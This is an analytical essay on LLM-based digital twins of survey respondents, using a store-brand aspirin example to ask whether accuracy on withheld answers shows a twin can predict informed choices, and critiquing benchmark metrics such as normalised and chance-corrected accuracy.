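# Digital twins and withheld answers: does predicting what people choose show what they would choose if better informed?

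## Actual choices and informed choices

In survey research, a digital twin is a large language model that receives extensive data about one real person and then answers questions as that person would. The data may be the transcript of a long interview, several hundred survey answers, or both. Firms hope to try out product ideas on digital twins before they pay for human respondents, and social scientists hope to pilot experiments on them. To test a twin, researchers withhold some of the person's answers from the model and check how well it predicts them. People give somewhat different answers when asked the same questions again two weeks later, and the best-known twins match the original answers nearly as well as these repeat answers do. Such results don't by themselves show that a system able to predict what a person chooses can also predict what the person would choose if better informed.

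Even in an ordinary purchase, a person's actual choice can differ from her informed choice. *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues, 2014) compares two packages of aspirin from CVS, an American pharmacy chain. A hundred Bayer tablets cost $6.29 and a hundred store-brand tablets cost $1.99, with the same active ingredient, dose and directions. Suppose a shopper buys Bayer because she mistakenly believes it is stronger. A digital twin that predicts "Bayer" is right about her actual choice, which is the one she makes with her current beliefs. Her informed choice is the one she would make once she had learned, and taken in, that both packages contain the same drug at the same dose. If she cares only about strength and price, she would then buy the store brand, so the prediction "Bayer" is wrong about her informed choice.

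Another shopper might hold the same false belief and still want Bayer after losing it. Perhaps she remembers that store-brand acetaminophen, another common painkiller, was recalled in 2006 because some pills could contain metal fragments, and she thinks a big brand takes more care. She learns about the ingredient and still pays the extra $4.30, so her actual and informed choices are the same. The shopper who would switch has made what can be called an affected choice, meaning one that differs from her informed choice. Both women buy the same package, so a researcher who sees only their purchases cannot tell which one would switch.

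### Informed of what?

What people would choose if better informed can depend on which facts they learn. The shopper who wants strength switches to the store brand if she learns that the drug and dose are identical, but she may switch back if she also learns about the recall. Bronnenberg and colleagues also mention a generic antidepressant that the US drug regulator found to work less well than the branded version, probably because of a different coating. A shopper who learned of that case might become wary of all generics, with or without good reason. A usable definition of an informed choice therefore has to be tied to a stated set of relevant facts, as what the same person would choose after learning and understanding them.

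To make an informed choice, a person has to understand the relevant facts, and being shown them may not be enough. CVS tells its customers to compare its aspirin with Bayer, but national brands still made up a quarter of the aspirin sold, by volume, in the purchase data that Bronnenberg and colleagues studied. They also cite a 1983 experiment in which telling consumers about the similarity of active ingredients had no discernible effect on what they selected. Those consumers may have understood the fact and had other reasons to pay for a brand, or they may not have understood it. If they didn't, the experiment recorded what people choose after being told a fact, and their informed choices remain unknown.

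Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, quotes the economist B. Douglas Bernheim's two-part definition of a mistaken choice. The person's picture of the options must conflict with the information available to them, and there must be another option that they would select if they saw the options correctly. Both shoppers have the wrong picture of Bayer, but only the one who would switch has made a mistake in Bernheim's sense. It is fairly easy to find a false belief by asking a factual question. Whether the belief leads to a mistaken choice depends on what the person would do without it, so calling a choice mistaken already involves a claim about what the person would choose if informed.

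Philosophers and welfare economists often have in mind something far more ambitious than correcting one belief. Fumagalli, using a formula from Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, defines a person's ideal preferences as those they would have with "complete information" and "unlimited cognitive abilities". What he calls informed preferences require only accurate information and considered judgement about the options, along with some consistency (someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C). He allows that information comes in degrees, and that how much is needed may vary with the person and the choice.

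Correcting one mistake is an even smaller departure from the actual person. The shopper who has learned about the ingredient keeps her ordinary memory, her habits, and her other mistaken beliefs about medicine, so she is clearly still enough like her former self to speak for her. Philosophers dispute whether the same is true of a fully informed shopper, who would know the pharmacology of aspirin and the manufacturing records of both companies.

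Belief in a brand may itself relieve pain. Bronnenberg and colleagues point to evidence of brand-related placebo effects and concede that informing consumers could therefore leave them worse off. A shopper who learns that the aspirin tablets are equivalent may lose that benefit, and it then makes sense for her to buy the cheaper ones. But if asked what her earlier, unsuspecting self should take, she might well answer "Bayer". Some accounts of welfare, including one that Fumagalli traces to the philosopher Peter Railton, identify what is good for a person with the advice her informed self would give her actual self. That advice can differ from her informed choice, which is what she would buy for herself once she knew.

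### Why anyone wants informed choices predicted

One reason comes from the theory of welfare. Many economists and some philosophers hold that people are well off to the extent that they get what they prefer. This view has trouble with people who prefer something harmful because they think it is good for them. Informed-preference theories therefore give weight to the preferences people form when they have accurate information. On such a theory, the shopper who wants only strength and value is better served by the $1.99 package, whichever one she chooses. Critics doubt that anyone can work out what these preferences are. The economist Robert Sugden calls the idea that economists can reconstruct them "a mirage", while Fumagalli replies that they often can, at least within bounds, by combining several sources of evidence. A digital twin that reliably predicted informed choices would be another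 valuable source.

Designers of AI assistants face the same difficulty. An assistant that reorders Bayer every month serves the preference that its user's behaviour reveals, and perpetuates her mistake. Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) lists, among the aims an AI system could serve, doing what the user would want if she were "rational and informed". *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not a sufficient guide. Informed preferences may not be sufficient either because, as Gabriel notes, a well-informed person can still want to harm herself or somebody else. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) offers a rival view, in which a good assistant helps the person make the most informed choice possible and stays agnostic about which option is best. Such an assistant would tell the shopper about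 the ingredient and leave the purchase to her. It would hardly need to predict her informed choice, except perhaps to judge which facts are worth her time.

### Why researchers score the actual choice

Researchers usually use people's actual choices as the standard because they can observe them. Gabriel similarly argues that AI systems can get data on revealed preferences, whereas informed preferences require "a corrective lens or filter" on what people visibly do, so an approach based on them is "no longer strictly empiricist". The same limit applies to scoring a digital twin, because a survey records what people answered but not what they would have answered had they known more.

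One of the main datasets, *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), includes a task quite close to the aspirin purchase. The researchers surveyed 2,058 Americans in four waves and, in the third, asked them to decide whether to buy each of 40 products at randomly selected prices. They withheld these answers from the model, along with the answers to a set of classic experiments on judgement and decision-making, and had it predict them from the person's other answers. In the fourth wave, which opened two weeks after the third had begun, they asked the same people the withheld questions again. Measured against the original answers, people's second answers scored 81.72 percent on average and the digital twins' predictions scored 71.72 percent.

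Test–retest consistency measures how often, or how closely, people give the same answer when asked the same question again. It serves as a benchmark because it would be odd to fault a twin for missing an answthat the person does not reliably repeat. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2026) used a similar retest with 1,052 American adults who had each completed a two-hour interview in 2024. On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the most accurate prompted twins matched 72.8 percent of the withheld answers, while the participants repeated 79.5 percent of their own answers. Researchers often divide the twin's score by the person's, as *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains, so 1.0 means that the twin matches the person's answers as well as the person does two weeks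 later.

All of this takes people's existing beliefs as given. If the shopper thinks Bayer is stronger when the study begins, she very probably still thinks so two weeks later, so her two answers agree. The retest then shows that her choice is stable, but a stable choice can rest on a mistake. A twin has to reproduce the effects of that mistake to be marked correct. If it predicted the store brand, it would be marked wrong, even if that is what she would choose if better informed.

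Digital twins sometimes err by answering as if they were better informed than the people they simulate. A language model contains many facts that the person does not know, and it is hard to make the model answer without using them. Toubia and colleagues asked participants to estimate the number of African countries in the United Nations after showing them either a high or a low number. People's estimates shifted towards the number they saw. The twins' answers did not, and 98.8 percent of the twins gave the correct answer, 54. The researchers ask whether digital twins are "improved" humans.

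It would be rash to treat such errors as predictions of informed choice, because a model's supplying a missing fact is no evidence of what a particular person would do with it. The twins also differed from people who had the relevant figures in front of them. Another question in the same study described a flu that kills 10 percent of those who catch it and a vaccine that prevents the flu but carries a 5 percent risk of death. About 45 percent of the human participants refused the vaccine, compared with only 4 percent of the twins. The question stated both risks, so ignorance of them cannot explain the refusals. Some people who refused may have misjudged the comparison. Others may have minded more about a death caused by their own decision, and they could still feel that way when fully informed. Because the twins accepted the vaccine for nearly everyone, their answers do not distinguish between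 these two groups.

Researchers can sometimes observe the informed choice as well, if the person has made only a single mistake. They can tell the shopper that the drug and dose are the same, check that she has understood, and ask her to choose again. They cannot observe a choice made with full information, because nobody ever has it, and this is a good practical reason for working with a stated set of facts. Researchers seldom test even the correction of a single mistake when they validate digital twins. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) notes that existing benchmarks mainly establish how well systems predict withheld responses or reproduce patterns of behaviour.

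Telling people a fact can also change their choices for reasons other than the fact itself. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly construct their preferences during an interaction, rather than only revealing them. A shopper who hears about the aspirin from an insistent salesman or chatbot may change her order to end the conversation. A researcher who sees her switch then has to work out how much of the change was due to the fact. One way to avoid this problem is to study people who already know the facts. Bronnenberg and colleagues found that pharmacists choose national-brand headache remedies 9 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for the average consumer. But a pharmacist's purchases are at best indirect evidence of what this particular shopper would do if better informed.

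So the evidence about digital twins is mostly about actual choices, while the welfare economist, and the designer who wants an assistant to look past its user's mistakes, need to know about informed ones. The question is what a twin's success at predicting actual choices shows about its ability to predict informed ones. Suppose one twin predicts that the shopper will choose Bayer because her other answers show that she usually buys well-known brands. Another twin makes the same prediction because her answers indicate that she wants the strongest tablet and believes Bayer is the strongest. Both predictions match the withheld answer. If each twin's instructions then add that the shopper now knows the tablets are equivalent, the twin that relies on her buying habits may well still predict Bayer, while the one that relies on her reasons has grounds to predict the store brand.

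## Predicting withheld survey answers: the two main studies

Both of the main studies of digital twins score a twin by how many withheld answers it matches, so neither would distinguish a twin that relies on the shopper's habits from one that relies on her reasons. One study gives the model a long interview about each person's life, and the other gives it several hundred of each person's answers to standard questionnaires. The studies also withhold different kinds of answer, which matters because information about a person helps a twin predict her attitudes but has not so far helped it predict what she does when money is at stake.

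### What the model receives

Park and colleagues recruited their participants in the summer of 2024 through a survey firm, with quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party. An AI interviewer conducted the two-hour interviews. It read scripted questions aloud, transcribed the replies, and used the language model GPT-4o to decide when to ask a follow-up question and when to move on. The script came from the American Voices Project, an interview study by other social scientists. By borrowing it, the researchers avoided writing an interview that happened to suit their test. The script starts with the person's life story and goes on to family, neighbourhood, work, health, politics, policing, religion and household finances. The average participant spoke about 6,500 words.

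Participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey and a 44-item personality questionnaire, played five economic games for money, and took part in five short experiments. About two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The results cover only the 1,052 people who completed both rounds. By the survey firm's count, they were 72 percent of those who finished the first round. Only 2.3 percent of the sample had no high-school diploma, compared with a target of 10.6 percent.

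To make a twin, the researchers put the whole interview transcript into the prompt of a general-purpose model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the latest version), followed by up to four survey questions and their answer options. They told the model to answer "exactly as this person would", using only what it could infer about the person. The prompt contained nothing about how other participants answered. The researchers also built a twin of each person from their other survey answers, and another from both the interview and those answers. As a demographics-only baseline, they gave the model only the person's age, gender, race, political ideology and party.

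*Database Report* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), the version of the Twin-2K-500 study published in the journal *Marketing Science*, used only questionnaires. In early 2025, participants spent an average of 2.4 hours in total on the four surveys, the first three of which contained 500 questions. The researchers gave GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, each person's answers to 412 of these questions: 14 on demographics, 279 on personality, 85 testing abilities such as numeracy and financial literacy, and 34 on economic preferences such as patience and willingness to take risks. They withheld the answers to the other 88, which were the 40 purchase decisions and 48 questions from 16 classic experiments on judgement. The prompt listed each question, its options and the person's answer as plain text, and the model filled in the withheld part of the survey.

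### How often the predictions match

The best-known figure in this field, 85 percent, comes from the first version of Park and colleagues' study, in 2024. In that version, twins running on GPT-4o with the interview in the prompt matched 68.85 percent of participants' answers to 177 General Social Survey questions, while participants matched 81.25 percent of their own answers two weeks later. Dividing the twins' accuracy by the participants' consistency gives a normalised accuracy of 0.85. The same kind of ratio, computed from correlations, was 0.80 for personality traits and 0.66 for the economic games. In the games, the interview twins' average error did not differ significantly from the baselines'.

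Park and colleagues have since changed much of the study but kept the same participants. They removed 27 survey questions that were too similar to interview questions, added the twins built from survey answers, switched to a newer model and retitled the paper. They also dropped a step in which GPT-4o first wrote notes on each person from the perspective of several social sciences, because the newer model did no better with those notes. The latest version is still a preprint, with no journal named. Several authors now have stakes in companies that simulate people with AI, but they designed the study and collected the data before founding those companies.

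On the remaining 150 questions, twins using GPT-4o had a normalised accuracy of 0.83 when built from the interview, 0.82 when built from survey answers and 0.86 when built from both, compared with 0.71 for the demographics-only baseline. With Claude Opus 5.5, the corresponding figures are 0.88, 0.88, 0.92 and 0.77. The paper now leads with raw accuracy and gives these ratios in a supplementary table.

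In raw accuracy, the interview twins built with Claude Opus 5.5 match 69.4 percent of answers and the demographics-only twins match 60.4 percent, a difference of 9 points. With GPT-4o the difference was 9.4 points. The newer model improved both kinds of twin by about the same amount, so the interview adds no more than it did with the older one. The demographics-only twins barely beat predicting the sample's most common answer to every question, which scores 59.3 percent and uses no information about the individual.

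The researchers also used a conventional statistical method, gradient-boosted decision trees, to predict the same withheld answers from each person's demographics and other survey answers. The trees matched 72.6 percent of the answers, almost the same as the 72.8 percent matched by the best prompted twins. They had an advantage over the twins, because they were trained on other participants' answers to the same question. But the trees only capture which answers tend to go together, and contain no account of why anyone holds an opinion. Because that is enough to reach this score, a twin's similar score is not evidence that it has understood anyone's reasons.

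A small amount of material also provides most of the benefit. When the researchers deleted a random 80 percent of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent. When they instead replaced the transcript with a bullet-pointed summary that kept the facts but not the person's way of talking, accuracy fell to 68.7 percent. Predicting the answers seems to require only a few relevant facts about a person, with the details that make the person distinctive adding little to the average score.

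In Twin-2K-500, the twins' accuracy of about 72 percent comes to 88 percent of test–retest consistency. This looks very close to the other study's result, but the two scores measure different things. Park and colleagues count a survey prediction as right only if it matches the person's answer exactly. Toubia and colleagues do the same for questions with two options, but for numerical answers they give partial credit, according to the formula

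accuracy = 1 − |prediction − answer| / range of possible answers.

If a person answers 5 on a six-point scale and the twin predicts 4, the twin scores 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. The researchers average the scores within each of 17 tasks and then across the tasks, so one question about a vaccine counts as much as all 40 purchase decisions together. Random guessing scores 59 percent. The researchers tried more than a dozen variations in model, format and instructions, and those listed in the paper scored between 67.9 and 71.9 percent.

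### Answers already in the prompt

A high score would mean little if the prompt contained the answers. One General Social Survey question asks whether the person's mother worked for pay for at least a year while they were growing up, and the interview script includes nearly the same question. To find such duplicates, Park and colleagues compared every survey question with every interview question, 54,694 pairs in all. They had a language model flag the pairs that asked for the same information, checked its work by hand, and removed the 27 questions they identified. With those questions left in, the interview twins would have scored 72.4 percent instead of 69.4.

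Participants can reveal their survey answers in an interview even when it doesn't repeat the survey's questions. For example, a participant asked about her health may say she is too ill to work, which also reveals that she doesn't have a job. To measure how often this happens, the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 search the transcripts of 200 participants for the answer to each survey question. On average, participants had stated the answer to 10.5 percent of the questions, and had either stated or implied it for 41.4 percent. Most of these questions were about facts of their lives or how they describe themselves. For political, social and moral attitudes, participants had stated or implied the answer about a quarter of the time, and had stated it outright only 1 or 2 percent of the time. On questions whose answers were neither stated nor implied in the transcript, the interview twins were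 still 5 points more accurate than the demographics-only twins.

A twin can legitimately use anything a person has said, but some remarks would be far more useful than others for predicting an informed choice. One participant said they no longer trusted banks because of the way banks had been going lately. If they learned that banks were sounder than they had thought, the twin would have some grounds for predicting a change of mind. Another participant called themselves very liberal on almost everything, from which the model inferred a view on the death penalty. That remark contains no belief about the death penalty that new information could correct, yet a twin gets equal credit for predicting either person's survey answer.

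The twins built from survey answers have an easier task in one respect, because the prompt leaves out the target question but keeps related ones. When the twin has to predict what someone thinks of sex before marriage, the prompt includes that person's view of sex between teenagers. The researchers also tested a stricter version that removes the target's whole group of questions, but the headline figures come from the looser one. For personality, they always removed every question about the trait being predicted. Using the same labelling method, they found that people's other survey answers stated or implied the withheld answer 54.8 percent of the time.

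This kind of overlap is harmless if the twin will only answer questions on familiar subjects. Park and colleagues advise against collecting interviews about fashion to predict answers about exercise. Predicting an informed choice is more likely to go beyond familiar subjects, because it concerns a person's reaction to something she doesn't yet know, and she may never have said anything close to it.

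Timing may also help the twins a little. Participants gave the interview and the survey answers in the same round as the answers the twins had to predict, so a passing mood could have affected all of them. When the researchers scored the twins against the second round of answers instead, accuracy fell slightly, from 72.8 to 70.7 percent for the combined twins and from 69.4 to 68.5 percent for the interview twins. The twins' ranking by accuracy stayed the same.

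Toubia and colleagues separated the input from the test more cleanly. They withheld all the classic experiments and all the purchase decisions, so the prompt never includes one purchase decision that could help predict another. It does include related material, such as a questionnaire on whether the person is a tightwad or a spendthrift, but a twin ought to use that sort of knowledge.

A greater difficulty with the experiments is that the model may have been trained on descriptions of them. Most come from well-known papers and stay as close as possible to the original wording. One is the "Linda problem", published by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in 1983, in which people judge a woman more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, although the first cannot be more probable than the second. A large language model's training data almost certainly includes many discussions of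 this problem. If the twins show the usual effect, they may be reproducing results from the literature rather than reflecting how the participants think.

Recall cannot be the whole explanation, since the twins failed to show some equally famous effects. Published results also describe groups, so they don't show how one participant's answer differed from another's. But knowing the usual answer can raise a twin's score on any question that most people answer alike. Later models could have a much greater advantage, because the Twin-2K-500 data are public and a developer might train a model on the participants' answers. Park and colleagues have not released their interviews, and other researchers must apply for access to the survey answers.

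### Attitudes, traits and choices

The withheld items fall into four kinds, and the twins predicted some kinds better than others. The table shows results for the twin with the most information about the person. Higher numbers are better for accuracy and worse for error.

| Withheld items | Measure | Simple baseline | Twin | Same people two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes, with some facts and behaviour (Park and colleagues) | Exact matches | 60.4% (demographics only) | 72.8% | 79.5% |
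| Personality traits (Park and colleagues) | Average error on a 1–5 scale | 0.65 (demographics only) | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Hypothetical choices and judgements (Toubia and colleagues) | Accuracy with partial credit | 59.2% (random guessing) | 71.7% | 81.7% |
| Choices with real stakes (Park and colleagues) | Average error on a 0–1 scale | 0.27 (demographics only) | 0.29 | 0.21 |

Knowing more about a person clearly helps the twins predict attitudes, but they still exaggerate how closely people's opinions follow their politics. The average strength of the correlation between an attitude and political ideology was 0.26 among the participants, 0.57 among twins given only demographics, and 0.38 among twins also given the interview and survey answers. So a twin is probably more likely to be wrong about a conservative who disagrees with other conservatives on some issue than about most people.

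How well the twins predict personality can depend heavily on the measure used. The questionnaire yields scores on five traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness, and Park and colleagues correlated each person's five scores with the twin's five predictions. The combined twins reached 0.86, but the demographics-only twins already reached 0.73. A twin can do well on this measure just by predicting that everyone is more agreeable than neurotic, because most people rate themselves that way. The size of the errors is a more revealing measure, and by it the demographics-only twins did no better than a method that assigns everyone the sample average. The combined twins closed about half the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency.

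Participants in Twin-2K-500 made hypothetical purchase decisions and received the same $37 for completing the study whatever they answered, so saying yes cost them nothing. On average, the twins, like people, became less willing to buy as the price rose, but they responded oddly to free products. In the experiments, ten comparisons between groups of participants showed the expected effect both times the researchers ran them. The twins fully reproduced five of these effects. For example, they were more willing to drive to another shop for a discount when it was a larger share of the price. They reproduced a sixth effect, anchoring, on only one of two questions. They did not reproduce the other four, and for one of these, sunk costs, their answers showed the opposite effect. Some of these failures occurred because the twins reasoned more correctly than the participants.

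Only the economic games involved real stakes, a small bonus of at most $10 that depended on the player's choices. In the dictator game, a player decides how much of $5 to give to a stranger. In the public goods game, four players each decide how much of $4 to put into a common pot, which the researchers double and divide equally. The other three games test trust, repayment of trust, and cooperation when each player could gain by defecting.

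Adding the interview and the survey answers did not improve predictions in the games. With both in the prompt, the twins' average error was 0.29, compared with 0.27 for demographics alone and 0.28 for predicting the average choice in each game. The differences in error between the five kinds of twin were not statistically significant, but the correlation between a person's choices across the games and the twin's predictions was significantly lower for the combined twins than for the demographics-only ones. Participants were fairly consistent when they played again, so random play does not explain the poor result.

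Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express without showing how those values translate into behaviour when there is something to gain. The transcripts also contained little relevant to the games. A model that searched them for clues found some basis for inferring a person's choice in only 5.5 percent of cases. Interviews about how people handle money with friends and strangers might work better. But the games most resemble an actual choice with consequences, and they are the items on which detailed knowledge of the person did not improve predictions.

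Both studies come close to testing how twins respond to information, because their experiments vary what people read. In one of Park and colleagues' five experiments, some participants read that a nursing-home employee had switched patients' medications on purpose, and others that it was unintentional. The researchers compared how many in each group chose to spend their time on a task about blame and punishment. Across the five experiments, the combined twins predicted well which treatment effects would be larger (correlation 0.92), but they typically made the effects almost five times too large. In an experiment where the participants showed practically no effect, the demographics-only twins showed a significant one and the combined twins did not.

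These results concern differences between groups. Each participant read only one version of the nursing-home story, so nobody knows how the same person would have responded to the other. When Toubia and colleagues repeated their between-group experiments two weeks later, they also gave each person the same version as before, because measuring consistency required it. Neither study tested whether a twin could predict how a participant's choice would change after a mistaken belief was corrected.

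## What a score near test–retest consistency means

A predictor with no information about a person scores well above zero on normalised accuracy, and the best possible predictor would usually score above 1. A score of 0.85 therefore doesn't mean that a twin is 85 percent of the way from the first to the second. The score also depends on how alike people are, because a twin can match many of a person's answers by predicting what almost everyone says.

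### Dividing by people's own consistency

Accuracy in the two main studies is either the share of answers that the twin matches exactly or, with partial credit, 1 minus the average error as a share of the answer range. Normalised accuracy divides the twin's accuracy by the person's test–retest consistency. Some results are correlations instead, which run from −1 to 1 and measure how closely high predictions go with high answers. Researchers normalise them in the same way:

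normalised correlation = correlation of predictions with answers / correlation of first answers with second answers.

Normalising avoids penalising a twin for missing answers that people don't reliably repeat. It also makes different kinds of question easier to compare. Park and colleagues found that their combined twins matched 83.8 percent of answers to yes/no questions but only 63.3 percent of answers on ordered scales. Participants repeated 88.4 percent of their own yes/no answers and 72.3 percent of their scale answers. So most of the 20-point difference in the twins' accuracy reflects people's lower consistency on the scales. The normalised accuracies are much closer, at about 0.95 for yes/no questions and 0.88 for scales.

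### Credit for guessing and for common answers

In the 2024 version of their study, Park and colleagues put the accuracy of random guessing at 27.03 percent. Someone who guessed every answer would therefore have a normalised accuracy of 27.03 / 81.25, or 0.33. To start the scale at zero, we can subtract the accuracy of guessing from both the twin's score and the person's:

chance-corrected accuracy = (twin's accuracy − chance) / (test–retest consistency − chance).

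For the 2024 interview twins, this gives (68.85 − 27.03) / (81.25 − 27.03), or about 0.77, instead of the well-known 0.85. The 0.77 is calculated from the study's figures and does not appear in the study.

Partial credit raises the score that guessing earns. If people's answers are spread evenly over a scale, a predictor that always names the middle is off by a quarter of the range on average and scores 75 percent. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used the partial-credit formula in a later study of the Twin-2K-500 participants and found that random answers scored 63 percent. For Toubia and colleagues' original twins, correcting for chance lowers the accuracy ratio from 0.88 to (71.7 − 59.2) / (81.7 − 59.2), or 0.56.

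Random guessing is also a very weak baseline. Anyone who knows a little about Americans can do better by guessing the answers most of them give, without knowing anything about the particular person. The table shows the latest results from Park and colleagues with the same correction applied, first using random guessing as the baseline and then using the sample's most common answer. The ratios come from the study's average scores, so they can differ from the published ones by about 0.01.

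| Information given to the twin | Answers matched | Divided by participants' consistency (79.5%) | Corrected for random guessing (35%) | Corrected for the most common answer (59.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 60.4% | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

Twins built from demographics alone score about three-quarters on the usual ratio but almost zero in the last column. The interview twins do much better, covering half the distance between the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer and the participants' own consistency. This is a real achievement, though a smaller one than 0.87 suggests.

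This correction is meant to separate what a twin captures about a particular person from what is true of people in general, not to show that a table of averages is a better product than a digital twin. One objection is that a researcher has to survey people to find their most common answer, whereas the twins made their predictions without seeing anyone else's answers. But an earlier survey can serve nearly as well. The most common answers in the 2022 General Social Survey matched 56.3 percent of the participants' answers on the 132 questions where Park and colleagues could make the comparison.

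On the Twin-2K-500 questions, the twins predicted participants' answers less accurately than a simple average did. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, predicted that each participant would answer each question with the other participants' average answer to it. These predictions reached 92.6 percent of test–retest consistency, while the twins, rescored in the same way, reached 89.0 percent. So a twin could score 89 percent or more with no information about the person it is supposed to simulate. Ahn and colleagues also reviewed 77 papers on simulated respondents and found six that compared predictions with each participant's answers across several questions. None of the six reported a comparison with the average answer.

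### Why the best possible score can be above 1

A predictor can score higher than a person's own test–retest consistency, even though that consistency looks like a natural upper limit. Her second answer depends partly on her mood and attention that day, so it is an imperfect predictor of her first. Suppose a shopper chooses Bayer 90 percent of the time and the store brand 10 percent of the time, independently on each occasion. Two of her choices agree if both are Bayer (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both are the store brand (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), so they agree 82 percent of the time. A predictor that always predicts Bayer is right 90 percent of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 0.90 / 0.82, or about 1.10.

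Twins have some of this advantage because they answer more consistently than people do. When Park and colleagues ran the interview twins of 200 participants a second time, the twins repeated 96 percent of their General Social Survey answers, while the participants themselves repeated 80 percent after two weeks.

We can't tell from a single retest how far the limit on prediction accuracy lies above people's consistency. Participants repeated 88.4 percent of their yes/no answers. If they were all like the shopper, and equally changeable on every question, the best possible predictor would be right about 94 percent of the time. If instead they never wavered on most questions and answered the rest as if tossing a coin, the best predictor could only guess at the rest, and would be right 88.4 percent of the time, as often as participants repeated themselves. The true limit could be either figure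 or anything in between.

Psychologists have a standard way to estimate the limit for correlations. Suppose each answer consists of a stable part and random noise, and people's first and second answers correlate at *r*. A perfect prediction of the stable part would correlate with the answers at the square root of *r*, which is higher than *r*. If *r* is 0.64, for example, the perfect prediction reaches 0.80, and its normalised correlation is 0.80 / 0.64, or 1.25. The psychologist Charles Spearman's correction therefore divides by the square root of *r*. Park and colleagues apply it in their latest version. On questions with ordered answers, the combined twins' predictions correlated with participants' answers at 0.64, and the participants' retest correlation was 0.76. Dividing 0.64 by 0.76 gives 0.84, while Spearman's correction, which also allows for the small variation in the twins' own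 answers, gives 0.74.

Both problems with the usual ratio make a twin look closer to the limit than it is, because credit for guessing raises the bottom of the scale and people's noisy second answers lower the top.

### Knowing people and knowing a person

Correlations remove some of the credit for guessing, but only if researchers calculate them the right way. They can check, for one person, whether the twin's predictions are higher on the questions where her answers are higher. Or they can check, for one question, whether the predictions are higher for the people whose answers are higher, which is the across-person correlation. The two results can be very different. In this invented example, three shoppers rate four statements from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree), with each twin's prediction in brackets.

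| Statement | Ann | Beth | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies should test medicines for safety | 7 (6) | 6 (7) | 5 (6) |
| I compare prices before I buy | 4 (5) | 6 (5) | 5 (6) |
| Well-known brands work better | 4 (3) | 2 (3) | 3 (4) |
| I enjoy taking tablets | 1 (2) | 2 (1) | 3 (2) |

Every prediction is off by one point, so the twins' accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 83 percent. Within each column, the predictions and answers correlate at about 0.9, because the twins correctly predict that everyone cares more about safety than about the pleasure of taking tablets. Within each row, the correlation is exactly zero. Ann believes most in well-known brands, for example, but the twins' answers rank Carol first. Predicting the average answer to each statement for all three women would have been more accurate, at 89 percent.

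Real digital twins show a similar pattern. For their interview twins, Park and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.83 across each person's five personality traits, but 0.56 across people for each trait. In the economic games, the correlations are 0.48 across each person's choices and 0.11 across people within each game. The participants' own consistency also differs, as their choices in the two rounds correlate at 0.90 across the games but only 0.44 across people.

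The direction of the correlation can also change which twin looks better. Across the games, the demographics-only twins had a higher correlation than the interview twins (0.56 versus 0.48), mainly because a twin can score well on this measure by predicting which games lead people to give more. Within each game, the interview twins were slightly better at telling generous players from selfish ones (0.11 versus 0.04). So the interviews may have contained a little information about how people play, but not enough to reduce the average error.

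Zhang and Ma (2026, *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*) found the same contrast when they built twins from the Twin-2K-500 data with several other language models. Accuracy was between 67.8 and 72.0 percent, similar to the original study. Correlations across each person's answers were medium to large, but most correlations across people were below 0.30. For about half of the tasks, the correlations across people were no higher than random answers might have produced.

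But twins' predictions do distinguish between people on some subjects. Park and colleagues report a fairly high across-person correlation of 0.64 for questions with ordered answers. This isn't strictly comparable with the ordinary correlations above, because it is an estimate for the continuous opinions assumed to lie behind the answer options. Most of these questions are about attitudes, and the combined twins had the person's answers to related questions. The low correlations come mostly from games and judgement tasks, where twins had less information to use.

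For an assistant that serves one individual, the across-person correlation on the relevant question matters more than a correlation across many questions. Ann's assistant can work out that she prefers safe medicine to dangerous medicine without a detailed model of her, but it needs one to work out whether she cares more about brands than other shoppers do. The across-person correlation measures how well a model predicts that kind of difference between people.

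The assistant needs more than a good across-person correlation, however, because twins' predictions can put people in the right order and still be wrong about each of them. Peng and colleagues imagine two people who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. One pair of twins predicts 3 and 3, and another predicts 3 and 5. All four predictions are off by one point, but only the second pair puts the two people in the right order. In one of their studies, giving the twins full information instead of demographics raised the across-person correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. The assistant also needs the errors to be small, and smaller than those it would make by treating its user as an average customer.

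A twin can also achieve some across-person correlation by capturing a person's tendency to give high ratings to everything. That tendency is real, but knowing it doesn't help anyone choose between two products for her. Ahn and colleagues separate this general tendency from the person's reactions to particular questions, and find that the reactions account for about 8.5 times as much of the stable variation in the Twin-2K-500 answers. The twins captured about a third of the general tendency but only a tenth of the particular reactions. They did far better on ten questions about which policies people support than on the other 29, even though people's answers were about equally stable on both sets. Ahn and colleagues can't say whether the twins lacked the relevant information on the other 29 or failed to use it.

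### What a retest can remove

Retesting can also show whether twins miss mainly the random part of people's answers. Ahn and colleagues subtracted the average answer to each question from everyone's answers, leaving only the differences between people. When the participants answered again, 61.2 percent of the variance in these differences persisted and 38.8 percent did not. The twins' predictions accounted for only 5.28 percent of the variance. Normalising is meant to avoid penalising twins for noise, but noise makes up less than half of the variance they missed. Most of what they missed was stable, and much of it was predictable, since a person's own earlier answer to the same question captured 58 percent of her stable reactions to particular questions.

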